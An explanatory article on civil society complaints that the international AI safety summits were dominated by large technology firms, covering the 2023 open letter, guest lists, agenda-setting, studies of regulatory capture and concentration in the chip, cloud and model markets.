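# Civil society criticism of the AI safety summits as dominated by large technology firms

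## The Bletchley summit and the open letter of October 2023

Governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea and the UK hosted a smaller, partly virtual summit from Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. Ministers attend, along with company executives, academics and some charities and campaign groups.

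Since the first summit, unions, rights groups, anti-monopoly campaigners and others in civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business) have complained that large technology firms have too much influence at these events. They often make three charges together. The representation charge is that the hosts left out the people most affected by AI. The agenda charge is that the summits favoured speculative future risks over harms AI already causes. The concentration charge is that the summits ignored, or even reinforced, the market power of a few AI firms. A critic can make any of these charges without the others, and a guest list that proved the first would be weak evidence for the third.

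### Why the UK called the first summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set out his reasons for the summit at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that governments had no shared understanding of the risks of AI and could not hope to work together on them without one. The UK also had a diplomatic opening. The EU and the US had already begun to shape regulation, and PoliticsHome, in *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, described frontier risk as a gap in knowledge that the UK could fill.

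The summit's declared subject was "frontier AI". The UK government (2023) used the term in *AI Safety Summit*, its introduction to the event, for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In practice, according to a government discussion paper, that mostly meant large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Officials chose to concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as a model helping someone to mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human intentions.

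The summit's agreements were voluntary. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but which contains no penalties. Some governments and companies also agreed on a plan to test new models before release, which had no legal force either. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants thought voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Any influence the companies had at Bletchley was therefore not over binding law but over which problems governments took up first, and perhaps over how soon regulation would come.

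### The letter and its signatories

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 signatories sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online.

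A broad coalition signed the letter. *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, in Computer Weekly, listed signatories including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, along with British unions such as Unite, Unison and Prospect. International union federations also signed, the largest of which had 191 million members. Other signatories had a background in official AI policy, including Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning.

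The number of organisations that signed the open letter is less certain than the headlines suggest. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, his release for Connected by Data, Cantwell-Corn first counted more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", which includes individuals, but a few lines later counted more than 100 "civil society organisations".

Some reports also misidentified signatories. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* listed the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the AI Council as signatories, but the coordinators had claimed only "individuals associated to" those bodies. The distinction matters because the institute co-hosted an official event before the summit and appears on the UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Signing the letter does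 not prove that a group was excluded from the summit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, signed and was invited. Mozilla signed, and the Mozilla Foundation was on the list of attendees.

### Reading the letter

The full text, which the TUC reproduced in its press release, runs to about 300 words. The signatories began by citing officials' statement that AI would "fundamentally alter" people's lives, their jobs and their dealings with each other, and argued that the people affected ought therefore to be present. They said the summit had "marginalised" affected workers and communities, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited".

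The signatories then criticised the summit's agenda, at greater length than anything else in the letter. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They contrasted these risks with harms "in the here and now": dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They added that frontier systems are "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". This came closest to alleging regulatory capture, in which rules or rule-makers come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. But the signatories wrote only that the corporations "seek" to shape the rules, and gave no evidence that they had succeeded.

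The signatories discussed market power in one sentence, the last in their list of present-day harms. They wrote that small businesses and artists are losing out and innovation is suffering while "a handful of big tech companies capture even more power and influence". The sentence supports their criticism that the summit's agenda neglects real, present-day problems. They named no company or market, and they did not say that the summit would make concentration worse.

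The open letter asked for a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work after it. It did not ask for anything that would reduce the power of large technology firms, such as investigating a merger, opening up cloud computing or breaking up a firm. *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by the shop workers' union Usdaw, likewise described a letter "calling for workers to be represented".

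The phrase "dominated by Big Tech" comes from the press releases, such as Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, and does not occur in the letter itself. "Big Tech" is the critics' name for the largest technology companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, often with Nvidia. The term fits frontier AI developers only loosely, since three of the seven that published safety policies for the summit (Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI) are not usually included. The coordinators were objecting to political influence rather than market share. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of letting AI businesses "set the UK's agenda", and Cantwell-Corn objected to the grip of "narrow interests" on AI policy.

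Other campaigners did ask for competition measures on the same day. The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, held a rival "People's AI Summit" in London on 30 October. Its announcement, *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), listed four demands, the first of which was "real competition in AI", including the break-up of monopolies. Cori Crider, director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, argued there that monopoly was the "one big thing missing" from Sunak's summit. She reasoned that people who see harmful posts on Instagram have few other places to go, so its owner, Meta, loses little business over them and makes enough profit to shrug off fines. She wanted Sunak to pass the Digital Markets Bill intact so that regulators could act against such firms.

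The demand was already in circulation, but the letter's coordinators left it out. Perhaps unions, rights groups, software makers and academics could agree more easily that they deserved a hearing than on how to address monopoly. In July 2026, two of the bodies behind the 2023 letter, Open Rights Group and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026), joined other groups in writing to a later prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their first request was for robust use of the competition regulator's powers, and they called for an "anti-monopoly" response. That position does not appear in the 2023 letter.

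### The communiqué from inside the summit

A few of the critics attended the summit. On 1 November, its first day, a group of civil society participants issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). (CDT is the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group.) Despite the title, they signed it during the summit, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) makes clear. The twelve signatories were five individuals and seven organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that itself works on extreme risks.

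These participants already had seats at the summit, and they wanted AI regulated by law. They called first for "real enforcement" of the laws that already apply to AI, then for new rules requiring independent testing at every stage of development and use, providing legal liability and redress when things go wrong, and giving regulators the power to impose sanctions. They also wanted research meant to inform policy to be free of industry influence, with access to data on terms set by regulators and researchers. The open letter makes no demands this specific. A government could have met much of its request by inviting more people, whereas meeting the communiqué's demands would have required legislation.

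The statements agree on the first two charges. The participants wrote that existing systems were already doing significant harm, and cited "a decade's worth of evidence." They also admitted to being a "limited few" who could not speak for all affected communities, and asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

They went further than the letter on concentration. "Competition concerns" appear in their list of documented harms, and near the end they warned that framing "a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts" risks "further concentrating power in the tech industry" and could produce rules unfit for their purpose. By this argument, the summit was neglecting market power and may also have been adding to it by deciding whose expertise counted. One participant, Amba Kak of AI Now, made a similar argument to the assembled leaders and executives the next day, in a speech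 published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

Still, the communiqué's signatories presented this as a risk and gave no case in which it had happened. They also proposed no competition remedy. Enforcing existing law could include competition law, but they did not say so.

### Sunak's case for putting catastrophic risk first

Sunak gave his Royal Society speech four days before the letter appeared, but it answered the charge about the agenda, which had been circulating for months. He placed loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He argued that leaders nevertheless had a duty to act, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" and so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving warnings.

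Critics distrusted that last step most. Two Amnesty researchers, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, wrote in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that the focus on existential threats mirrored the tech industry's own narrative. They have a point about Sunak's wording, since he cited the developers as authorities. But it is hard to maintain that frontier risk was merely an industry talking point, because companies were not the only ones worried. Before the Seoul summit, the University of Oxford (2024) publicised a paper arguing that governments were doing far too little about the prospect of very powerful AI, and that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

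A small chance of disaster is a reason to discuss it, but does not by itself justify giving it most of a summit. To justify that focus, the government also argued for a division of labour. Officials wrote that bias, misinformation and mass automation were "best addressed" through domestic policy and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe. Bletchley was meant to fill a gap without duplicating that work.

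The defence is reasonable if other forums deal with present harms, but Nolan and Maryam doubted that they would. The Council of Europe was then negotiating a binding treaty on AI and human rights, and they accused the UK and the US of trying to weaken it by leaving out the private sector. If they were right, the UK government was leaving present harms to a forum where it was also trying to limit what could be done about them. This seems a better objection than the complaint that catastrophic risk is remote, because it starts from Sunak's own reasoning.

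Sunak said that governments should not rely on AI firms "marking their own homework", and the communiqué's signatories used nearly the same phrase. But Sunak asked how Parliament could write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and instead offered a public AI Safety Institute to test models. The signatories replied, in effect, that gaps in the research were no excuse for delay in addressing harms already well understood.

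### What the letter can prove

The letter is very strong evidence of what its signatories believed and wanted, since it is a public document that they wrote and signed. It is much weaker evidence of who shaped the summit, because the coordinators drew their conclusions before the first session and cited no minutes, drafts or programme.

The letter's effect is also hard to trace. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data wrote in its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that it was pleased to see the letter and its arguments "across lots of Summit media coverage", but it did not claim that the letter had changed the summit itself. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 49 entries, from the Financial Times to local radio.

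Earlier criticism of the summit in general seems to have moved the government somewhat. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the plan had at first been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that it widened to take in misinformation after feedback over the summer. A UK government digest of 24 preparatory events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), recorded worries about monopoly and regulatory capture. Capture came up partly as an argument against complex regulation, on the ground that only the largest companies could afford to comply. This was nearly the opposite of what the communiqué's signatories feared.

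The declaration does not mention competition or market power. One sentence near the end of the chair's summary notes that participants "discussed the risks of market concentration and the potential challenges of monopolisation". Officials did not record who raised the subject or who answered.

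## Who attended the summits and who set their programmes

The open letter's coordinators called the Bletchley summit "dominated by Big Tech" two days before it opened. The UK government published lists of the organisations at Bletchley and Seoul, so anyone can check who attended. Dominance could also mean control over the programme or over what governments decided, but there is much less evidence about either.

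### Counting the guest lists

For Bletchley, the UK government listed 46 organisations under academia and civil society and 40 under industry. Its *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 9 under academia and civil society and 18 under industry for the smaller second summit.

| Category | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
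| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Total | 120 | 50 |

The Bletchley figures leave out the UK itself, while the Seoul figures include both hosts.

Academia and civil society outnumbered industry at Bletchley, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that industry dominated numerically. At Seoul, there were two industry entries for each one from academia and civil society. Big Tech in the narrow sense was a small group on both lists. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had six of the 120 entries at Bletchley, where Google and Google DeepMind were listed separately. The same firms except Nvidia had four of the 50 entries at Seoul. The industry group at Bletchley was mixed. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, 18 of them large established firms and 16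 start-ups or scale-ups. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

Neither list includes a trade union. The Bletchley list does include techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, so the sector's employers had a representative body there but its workers did not. This is the clearest evidence in the lists for the criticism about representation.

The official categories also make civil society look larger than it was. Of the 46 entries under academia and civil society at Bletchley, 17 are universities or centres within them, including three from Oxford. The heading also covers Open Philanthropy, a funder; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British state funder of research; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and a human rights commission of the African Union. It includes Cohere for AI, a research lab belonging to the company Cohere, which is itself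 listed under industry. Conversely, officials put EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, a philanthropic network, under industry. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, appears under academia and civil society on the first list and under industry on the second.

A stricter count of Bletchley would exclude the 17 university entries, two other academic institutes, Cohere's lab, and eight entries that are national academies and institutes, funders, or state and intergovernmental bodies. That leaves 18 organisations, or 15 per cent of the total, against about 40 from industry. The same count leaves five at Seoul. Others would classify some names differently, but only a very generous classification would make charities, think tanks and campaign groups as numerous as companies. The 18 do not all share the letter's outlook.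 They include the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign about catastrophic risk, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias.

Matt Clifford, an investor who helped plan the summit, had defended a short guest list before the event. He said the venue was small and the government wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. Tech Monitor quoted his plan to split the places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and international civil society. He thought it appropriate for the invited companies to be "those building the most powerful models" because the subject was frontier risk. He denied that this would help large firms shut out competitors, and said the aim was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

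This argument is fair for a summit on frontier risk, but it does not fit the list officials published, which included Sony, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the German defence start-up Helsing. None of them was a leading builder of frontier models. Attendance also seems to have exceeded the plan, since Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported about 150 attendees. The organisers found places for Sony and techUK, so a shortage of space was not a good reason for having no union.

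### The second day at Bletchley

The lists do not show which organisations attended which sessions. This mattered at Bletchley, where the UK government's programme for the second day planned for Sunak to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described two sessions led by Sunak. The first was for governments and international bodies, including the US, the EU and the UN. Companies, academics and civil society joined the second to discuss action over the coming year, particularly the plan for state-backed testing of models before release. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI were among the company leaders expected at the second session.

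An item on the AI Now Institute's website described its executive director, Amba Kak, as "one of three civil society representatives at the summit table". This presumably means the second day, when Kak warned leaders and executives about the concentration of power in the industry. It cannot mean the whole summit, because the guest list included many more civil society organisations. If it does mean the second day, the companies that The National named outnumbered civil society by two to one in the session on testing, which was among the summit's most practical business. The comparison is loose, because The National was writing beforehand and named only some of the companies, and academics also had seats.

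Later summits may have followed the same pattern. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that organisers had "consistently" set aside the second day for closed talks between government and industry, with a "vanishingly small minority" from civil society. Kak, one of the paper's four authors, also gave the earlier account, so the two are not fully independent. The paper gives no attendance figures for Seoul or Paris.

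### How the UK drew up the Bletchley programme

The UK government set five objectives for the summit, invited comment after publishing them, and released the programme on 16 October. The first day had eight roundtables. Four covered the risks from misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. None of the eight descriptions mentions jobs, working conditions or competition.

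Clifford later told a committee of the UK Parliament that the organisers had taken "a quite broad view" and regarded bias and discrimination as aspects of safety. One roundtable covered bias along with election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality, while loss of control had its own roundtable.

The UK government's better reply to the charge of poor representation is that it held or supported 24 events before the summit. It acknowledged that attendance at the summit was limited and presented these events as a way for others to be heard. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and ministers attended most of the events. Officials named six partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. Two of the partners were business networks and none was a union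 or rights group, though such groups may well have attended the events.

The timing weakens this reply more than the choice of partners does. Because the objectives came first, participants could comment on how to pursue them but had little chance to argue that frontier risk was the wrong subject. According to Michael Birtwistle, though, some earlier feedback had widened the plan to include misinformation.

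This evidence suggests that officials set the programme, but it doesn't show who persuaded them. They said they had "engaged extensively with frontier AI companies" before the summit, but did not record which topics the companies had proposed. Scientific American pointed to the vocabulary as a clue. "Frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers had set up to promote safety and which was also invited to the summit. The first roundtable on solutions was about "Responsible Capability Scaling", a phrase close to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published shortly before. The similar wording suggests company influence, but officials and companies may simply have been reading the same papers.

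### The 793 events at New Delhi

The summit in New Delhi was closer to a trade fair than a meeting. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put the number of recorded participants at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Attendance figures are not very informative at that scale, and Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, looked instead at who organised the sessions. Apar Gupta, the founding director of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, published his analysis the day before the summit opened.

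Gupta examined 793 public events and found that Indian central and state government bodies had helped to organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. That would leave about a quarter for universities, charities and everyone else. In what he called a "rough keyword analysis", he also found that words such as "innovation", "productivity" and "scale" were common in the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries.

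His third finding was that chief executives had a "CEO Roundtable" and a part in the "Leaders' Plenary", while civil society had no session with comparable prestige or similar access to heads of state. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) recorded Prime Minister Narendra Modi meeting the heads of more than two dozen technology and industrial firms at one such session, where Google's chief executive spoke about a $15 billion AI hub in India.

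Gupta published no rules for classifying organisers, no word counts and no dataset with the article, and he did not explain how he treated an event that a ministry and a company had organised together. His keyword comparison is uneven because he looked for business words across the whole agenda but for rights words only in plenary titles, which are few and short. The absence of a civil society plenary is his most reliable finding because it does not depend on how he classified organisers or counted words.

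Even if the percentages are accurate, they do not show that Big Tech ran the programme, because the Indian government has the largest share and the 35 per cent combines the largest technology companies with start-ups and chambers of commerce. Gupta said that the government and large technology companies together had the power to set the agenda. Alanoca and Okolo also cited an Internet Freedom Foundation mapping of the agenda, but this appears to be the same work and so adds no independent support.

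Civil society had more ways into this summit than into Bletchley. IndiaAI, the government programme behind the event, invited non-profits to propose official pre-summit events, and members of the public could attend the summit. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, reported that civil society sessions were on the main agenda and that more than 400 people came to a side event they had helped to run. But the organisers did not admit civil society on the day Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues described a "participation paradox", in which governments increasingly invite these groups to speak but still largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. They saw a similar pattern in Paris, where the hosts had created a steering committee and working groups but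 restricted access to the main summit.

### Whether presence brought influence

If civil society groups can attend without having influence, so can companies. An executive who attends may persuade ministers or may only listen to them. Two academic studies have examined industry influence more directly, though neither was designed to explain how decisions were made at the summits.

The earlier one, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), concerns policy in the United States. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies try to shape policy. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings, came next with 13 interviews, and the capture of academic research came up in 10.

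The interviewees gave examples that could easily apply to a summit. One, from a British think tank, described companies holding workshops for policymakers to influence which AI risks they consider most important. Others worried that regulators will treat voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, as their default starting point. Another complained that attention to text and image generators leaves police and military uses of AI unexamined, a concern similar to the letter's complaint about neglected present harms.

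But the experts mostly described arguments against regulation, such as the claim that rules would make the US lose its race with China, rather than companies steering governments' attention towards catastrophic risk. One said that industry figures dismiss fears about AI by saying that the people who build it are not afraid. These accounts fit the later summits, which emphasised investment and innovation, better than they fit Bletchley.

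Wei and colleagues counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it had produced a policy against the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI met that standard. The sample was small and not random. It included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer also showed each expert a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. Such interviews are good evidence of what informed observers have noticed, but they cannot establish that a company's argument changed a minister's mind. Wei and colleagues added that capture might look very different in international institutions.

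The later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is more closely connected with the summits, though less closely than it first appears. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In their online summary, they described all 100 articles as published around the UK, South Korea and France summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

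Birhane and colleagues drew 75 of their 100 articles from Reuters reports on AI policy in the US, the EU or the UK, which they found through Google News. They sampled 26 from October 2023 to February 2024, a period that covered both the Bletchley summit and the AI Act talks, 16 from around the Seoul summit and 33 from around the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit came too late to be included. The other 25 articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and had deliberately built around regulation and capture.

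The summits therefore determined the dates of the sample, but the articles did not have to be about the summits. Each article needed one of many relevant words in its headline, such as "summit", "Musk", "Nvidia" or "antitrust", so a report on a copyright dispute from the month before the Paris summit could qualify. The method of selection also greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-collected articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The low figure probably reflects what Reuters can report more than how much lobbying took place, since private persuasion seldom makes the news.

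The total of 249 also depends heavily on judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. Their definition is much broader than Wei and colleagues' and includes exaggerated claims for a technology and breaches of copyright or privacy law, whether or not any policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues stated that they had not measured the extent of capture and that their results do not show its effect on regulation.

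Still, they did record the arguments that companies and governments used. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about catastrophic risk. Both studies thus give some support to the idea that industry shapes what governments talk about, but little to the idea that it does so by frightening them about the distant future.

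### The case for giving companies a seat

Many people who share the critics' worries would still want companies at the summits. Governments cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, and much of the knowledge about frontier systems exists only inside the firms. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, which was on the guest list, asked whether it was good for world leaders and the technology industry to work together on AI risk, and answered "unquestionably yes". Even the civil society participants who issued the joint statement at Bletchley asked for independent researchers to have access to data, which companies would have to provide.

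*Tech at the Table* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, accepts that international bodies need firms' knowledge. But it argues that nobody has defined which firms take part, why, how governments use their advice, or what the firms must answer for afterwards. It proposes that companies should take part in specified roles and report in a form outsiders can assess, with accountability built into the institution. The center's related paper, *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, argues that keeping public authority apart from private capability has costs for states as well as firms.

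On this view, company participation is useful only under conditions that the summits have so far lacked, which partly supports the critics. The usual defence of company participation is that executives can be held to promises they make in front of governments. Hickok and colleagues found no system for tracking commitments from one summit to the next, and no permanent secretariat that could run one, so in practice outsiders have had to check whether companies kept their word.

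Companies may be less opposed to stricter arrangements than critics assume. The New York researchers surveyed 32 people or organisations in the private sector, and the largest group thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The researchers cautioned that the sample was too small to establish the position of the private sector as a whole.

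## The argument that a few firms control AI

Amba Kak of AI Now expanded on the open letter's one-sentence economic argument in her speech on the second day at Bletchley. She said that a way of thinking about AI she had heard at the summit would help a handful of private companies tighten their hold on the economy.

### From larger models to fewer firms

Kak said that people at the summit talked as though greater scale simply meant greater capability, and as though models would inevitably grow. Larger models need more chips, data and cloud computing (processing power rented from a provider's data centres), and few firms control these. Kak named Nvidia, which had a near monopoly in chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. She added that the big platforms had data nobody else could get. A government that takes growth in scale for granted therefore helps to raise demand for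 what those companies own.

Kak said this was bad for innovation and national security, deepened global inequality, and gave a few private actors too much influence over political institutions. She also warned of "single points of failure" in finance, a concern she attributed to the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England.

She did not explain how such a failure would happen, but Vipra and Korinek (2023) had done so that September in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They pointed out that every product built on a model can inherit its errors. Someone who tampers with the training data may corrupt all of those products at once, and a provider that withdraws access can ruin the businesses that rely on it. If many banks used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once.

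Most of Kak's argument is about markets and can be tested with figures. Her argument about the summit is weaker. The plan to test models before release does not require anyone to buy more chips, and Kak named no summit decision that had expanded these firms' markets. She noted that governments were already acting elsewhere. President Biden had just asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, to consider rules on fair competition in AI, and the UK's competition authority had published a report on language models. Kak meant this as a criticism of the summit, but it also fit the hosts' argument for a division of labour.

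### How one advantage leads to another

Two weeks after Bletchley, the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, made the case at greater length in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023). It linked misinformation, the decline of news and the exploitation of workers to the existing power of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain*, FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said at a launch event held by the two institutes that the largest technology companies owned or controlled most of what a firm needs to dominate AI, from semiconductors to the user interface.

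*Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), which the Open Markets Institute published with Mozilla a year later, gives the fullest account of how these advantages combine. Training an advanced model costs more than most start-ups can raise, so they turn to a cloud company for money and computing power. In return, the cloud company gets a large customer, a stake in the start-up and sometimes early or exclusive use of its technology. By 2024, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had together invested $6 billion in Anthropic. The cloud company can then build the models into products that people already use, such as office software or a search engine. Those users generate data that improves the models, and the profits pay for more data centres.

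Von Thun and Hanley warned that partners would have less reason to compete with each other, and that a cloud company selling its own models would have a reason to favour them over the rival models it hosts. Their best evidence comes from regulators in the UK, France and the Netherlands, who had found cloud companies charging customers to move their data out and using technical limits to stop them switching.

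Much of the rest of the argument is prediction. Von Thun and Hanley acknowledged that the largest firms had not yet fully entrenched their power over AI, and that they had inferred some of the dangers from how these firms had behaved in older markets. Their prediction that Microsoft would be reluctant to compete directly with OpenAI's technology already looks doubtful, because by 2025 Microsoft had set up a competing AI division.

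Critics have proposed remedies that target the sources of these firms' control. In 2023 the Open Markets Institute wanted governments to separate cloud computing from the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. Von Thun and Hanley added that regulators should cancel exclusive partnerships, guarantee fair access to computing power and make it easier for customers to switch provider. In a joint submission to the European Commission (*Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators*), the Open Markets Institute, AI Now, Foxglove, ARTICLE 19 and others asked for acquisitions by dominant firms to be presumed illegal unless the buyer can prove them harmless. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes sample legislation.

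Parliaments and competition authorities could do all of this without a summit. But Von Thun and Hanley wanted governments to cooperate because the companies operate across borders, and a summit could help with that.

### Why cheaper models may not help

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. This seemed to undermine Kak's argument, since a small firm might now compete without vast data centres. Kak and her colleague Sarah Myers West replied that year in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's annual report. They argued that cloud companies gain either way. If computing power stays scarce, these companies control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce, so people use AI more and the cloud companies sell more computing power.

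Critics also stressed the large firms' control over distribution. Google can put its models in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can do the same with its office software. On the day that DeepSeek's release knocked nearly 17 per cent off Nvidia's share price, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

One day's trading is weak evidence, and an argument in which every outcome favours the same firms is hard to test. Cheaper computing could hurt a cloud company that had built too many data centres if demand grew more slowly than expected. The argument would be much weaker if the three largest cloud companies lost market share to competitors, or if AI developers could easily switch to other providers.

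### Chips, cloud and models in 2026

The account of the chip market is the hardest to update. Von Thun and Hanley estimated, using figures from press articles of 2023 and early 2024, that Nvidia in design and the Taiwanese company TSMC in manufacturing held roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the most advanced chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have since been developing their own chips. This may weaken Nvidia, but it does little for smaller developers and expands the cloud companies' business into chips.

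Recent figures for cloud computing support the critics. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm Synergy reported in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Von Thun and Hanley put their share at about two-thirds in 2024, so it barely changed while the market grew quickly. Quarterly spending across the market rose by $43 billion in a year, to $143 billion.

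The three do compete with one another. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Google's share in the third quarter was three points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's three points lower. Amazon is still the largest, with cloud revenue of $46 billion that quarter (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), or about 27 per cent of the market. Cloud computing is therefore an oligopoly, with no single firm close to a monopoly. These figures are only a rough guide to AI, because they include ordinary storage and hosting and leave out data centres that companies build for their own use.

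Concentration is weakest in the models. Anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers or a partner's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the benchmark score of each leading open-weight model and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one was 177 days behind, and it hardly challenges Big Tech because Amazon makes it.

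Other estimates show a larger lag for open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The private tests are probably more reliable, since developers cannot train on the questions. Raschka also cautioned that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

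Even ten months is a short lead by the standards of most monopolies, but customers have mostly stayed with the closed models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech that put closed models at about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. It attributes this to the cost of switching once a business has built its software around one provider. The newsletter Interconnects gives a simpler explanation: the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people will pay for that. Both explanations may be true. The closed models' share may have changed since the Brookings article appeared in January, because open-weight models now compete strongly on price. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best of them three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 per cent of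 the price.

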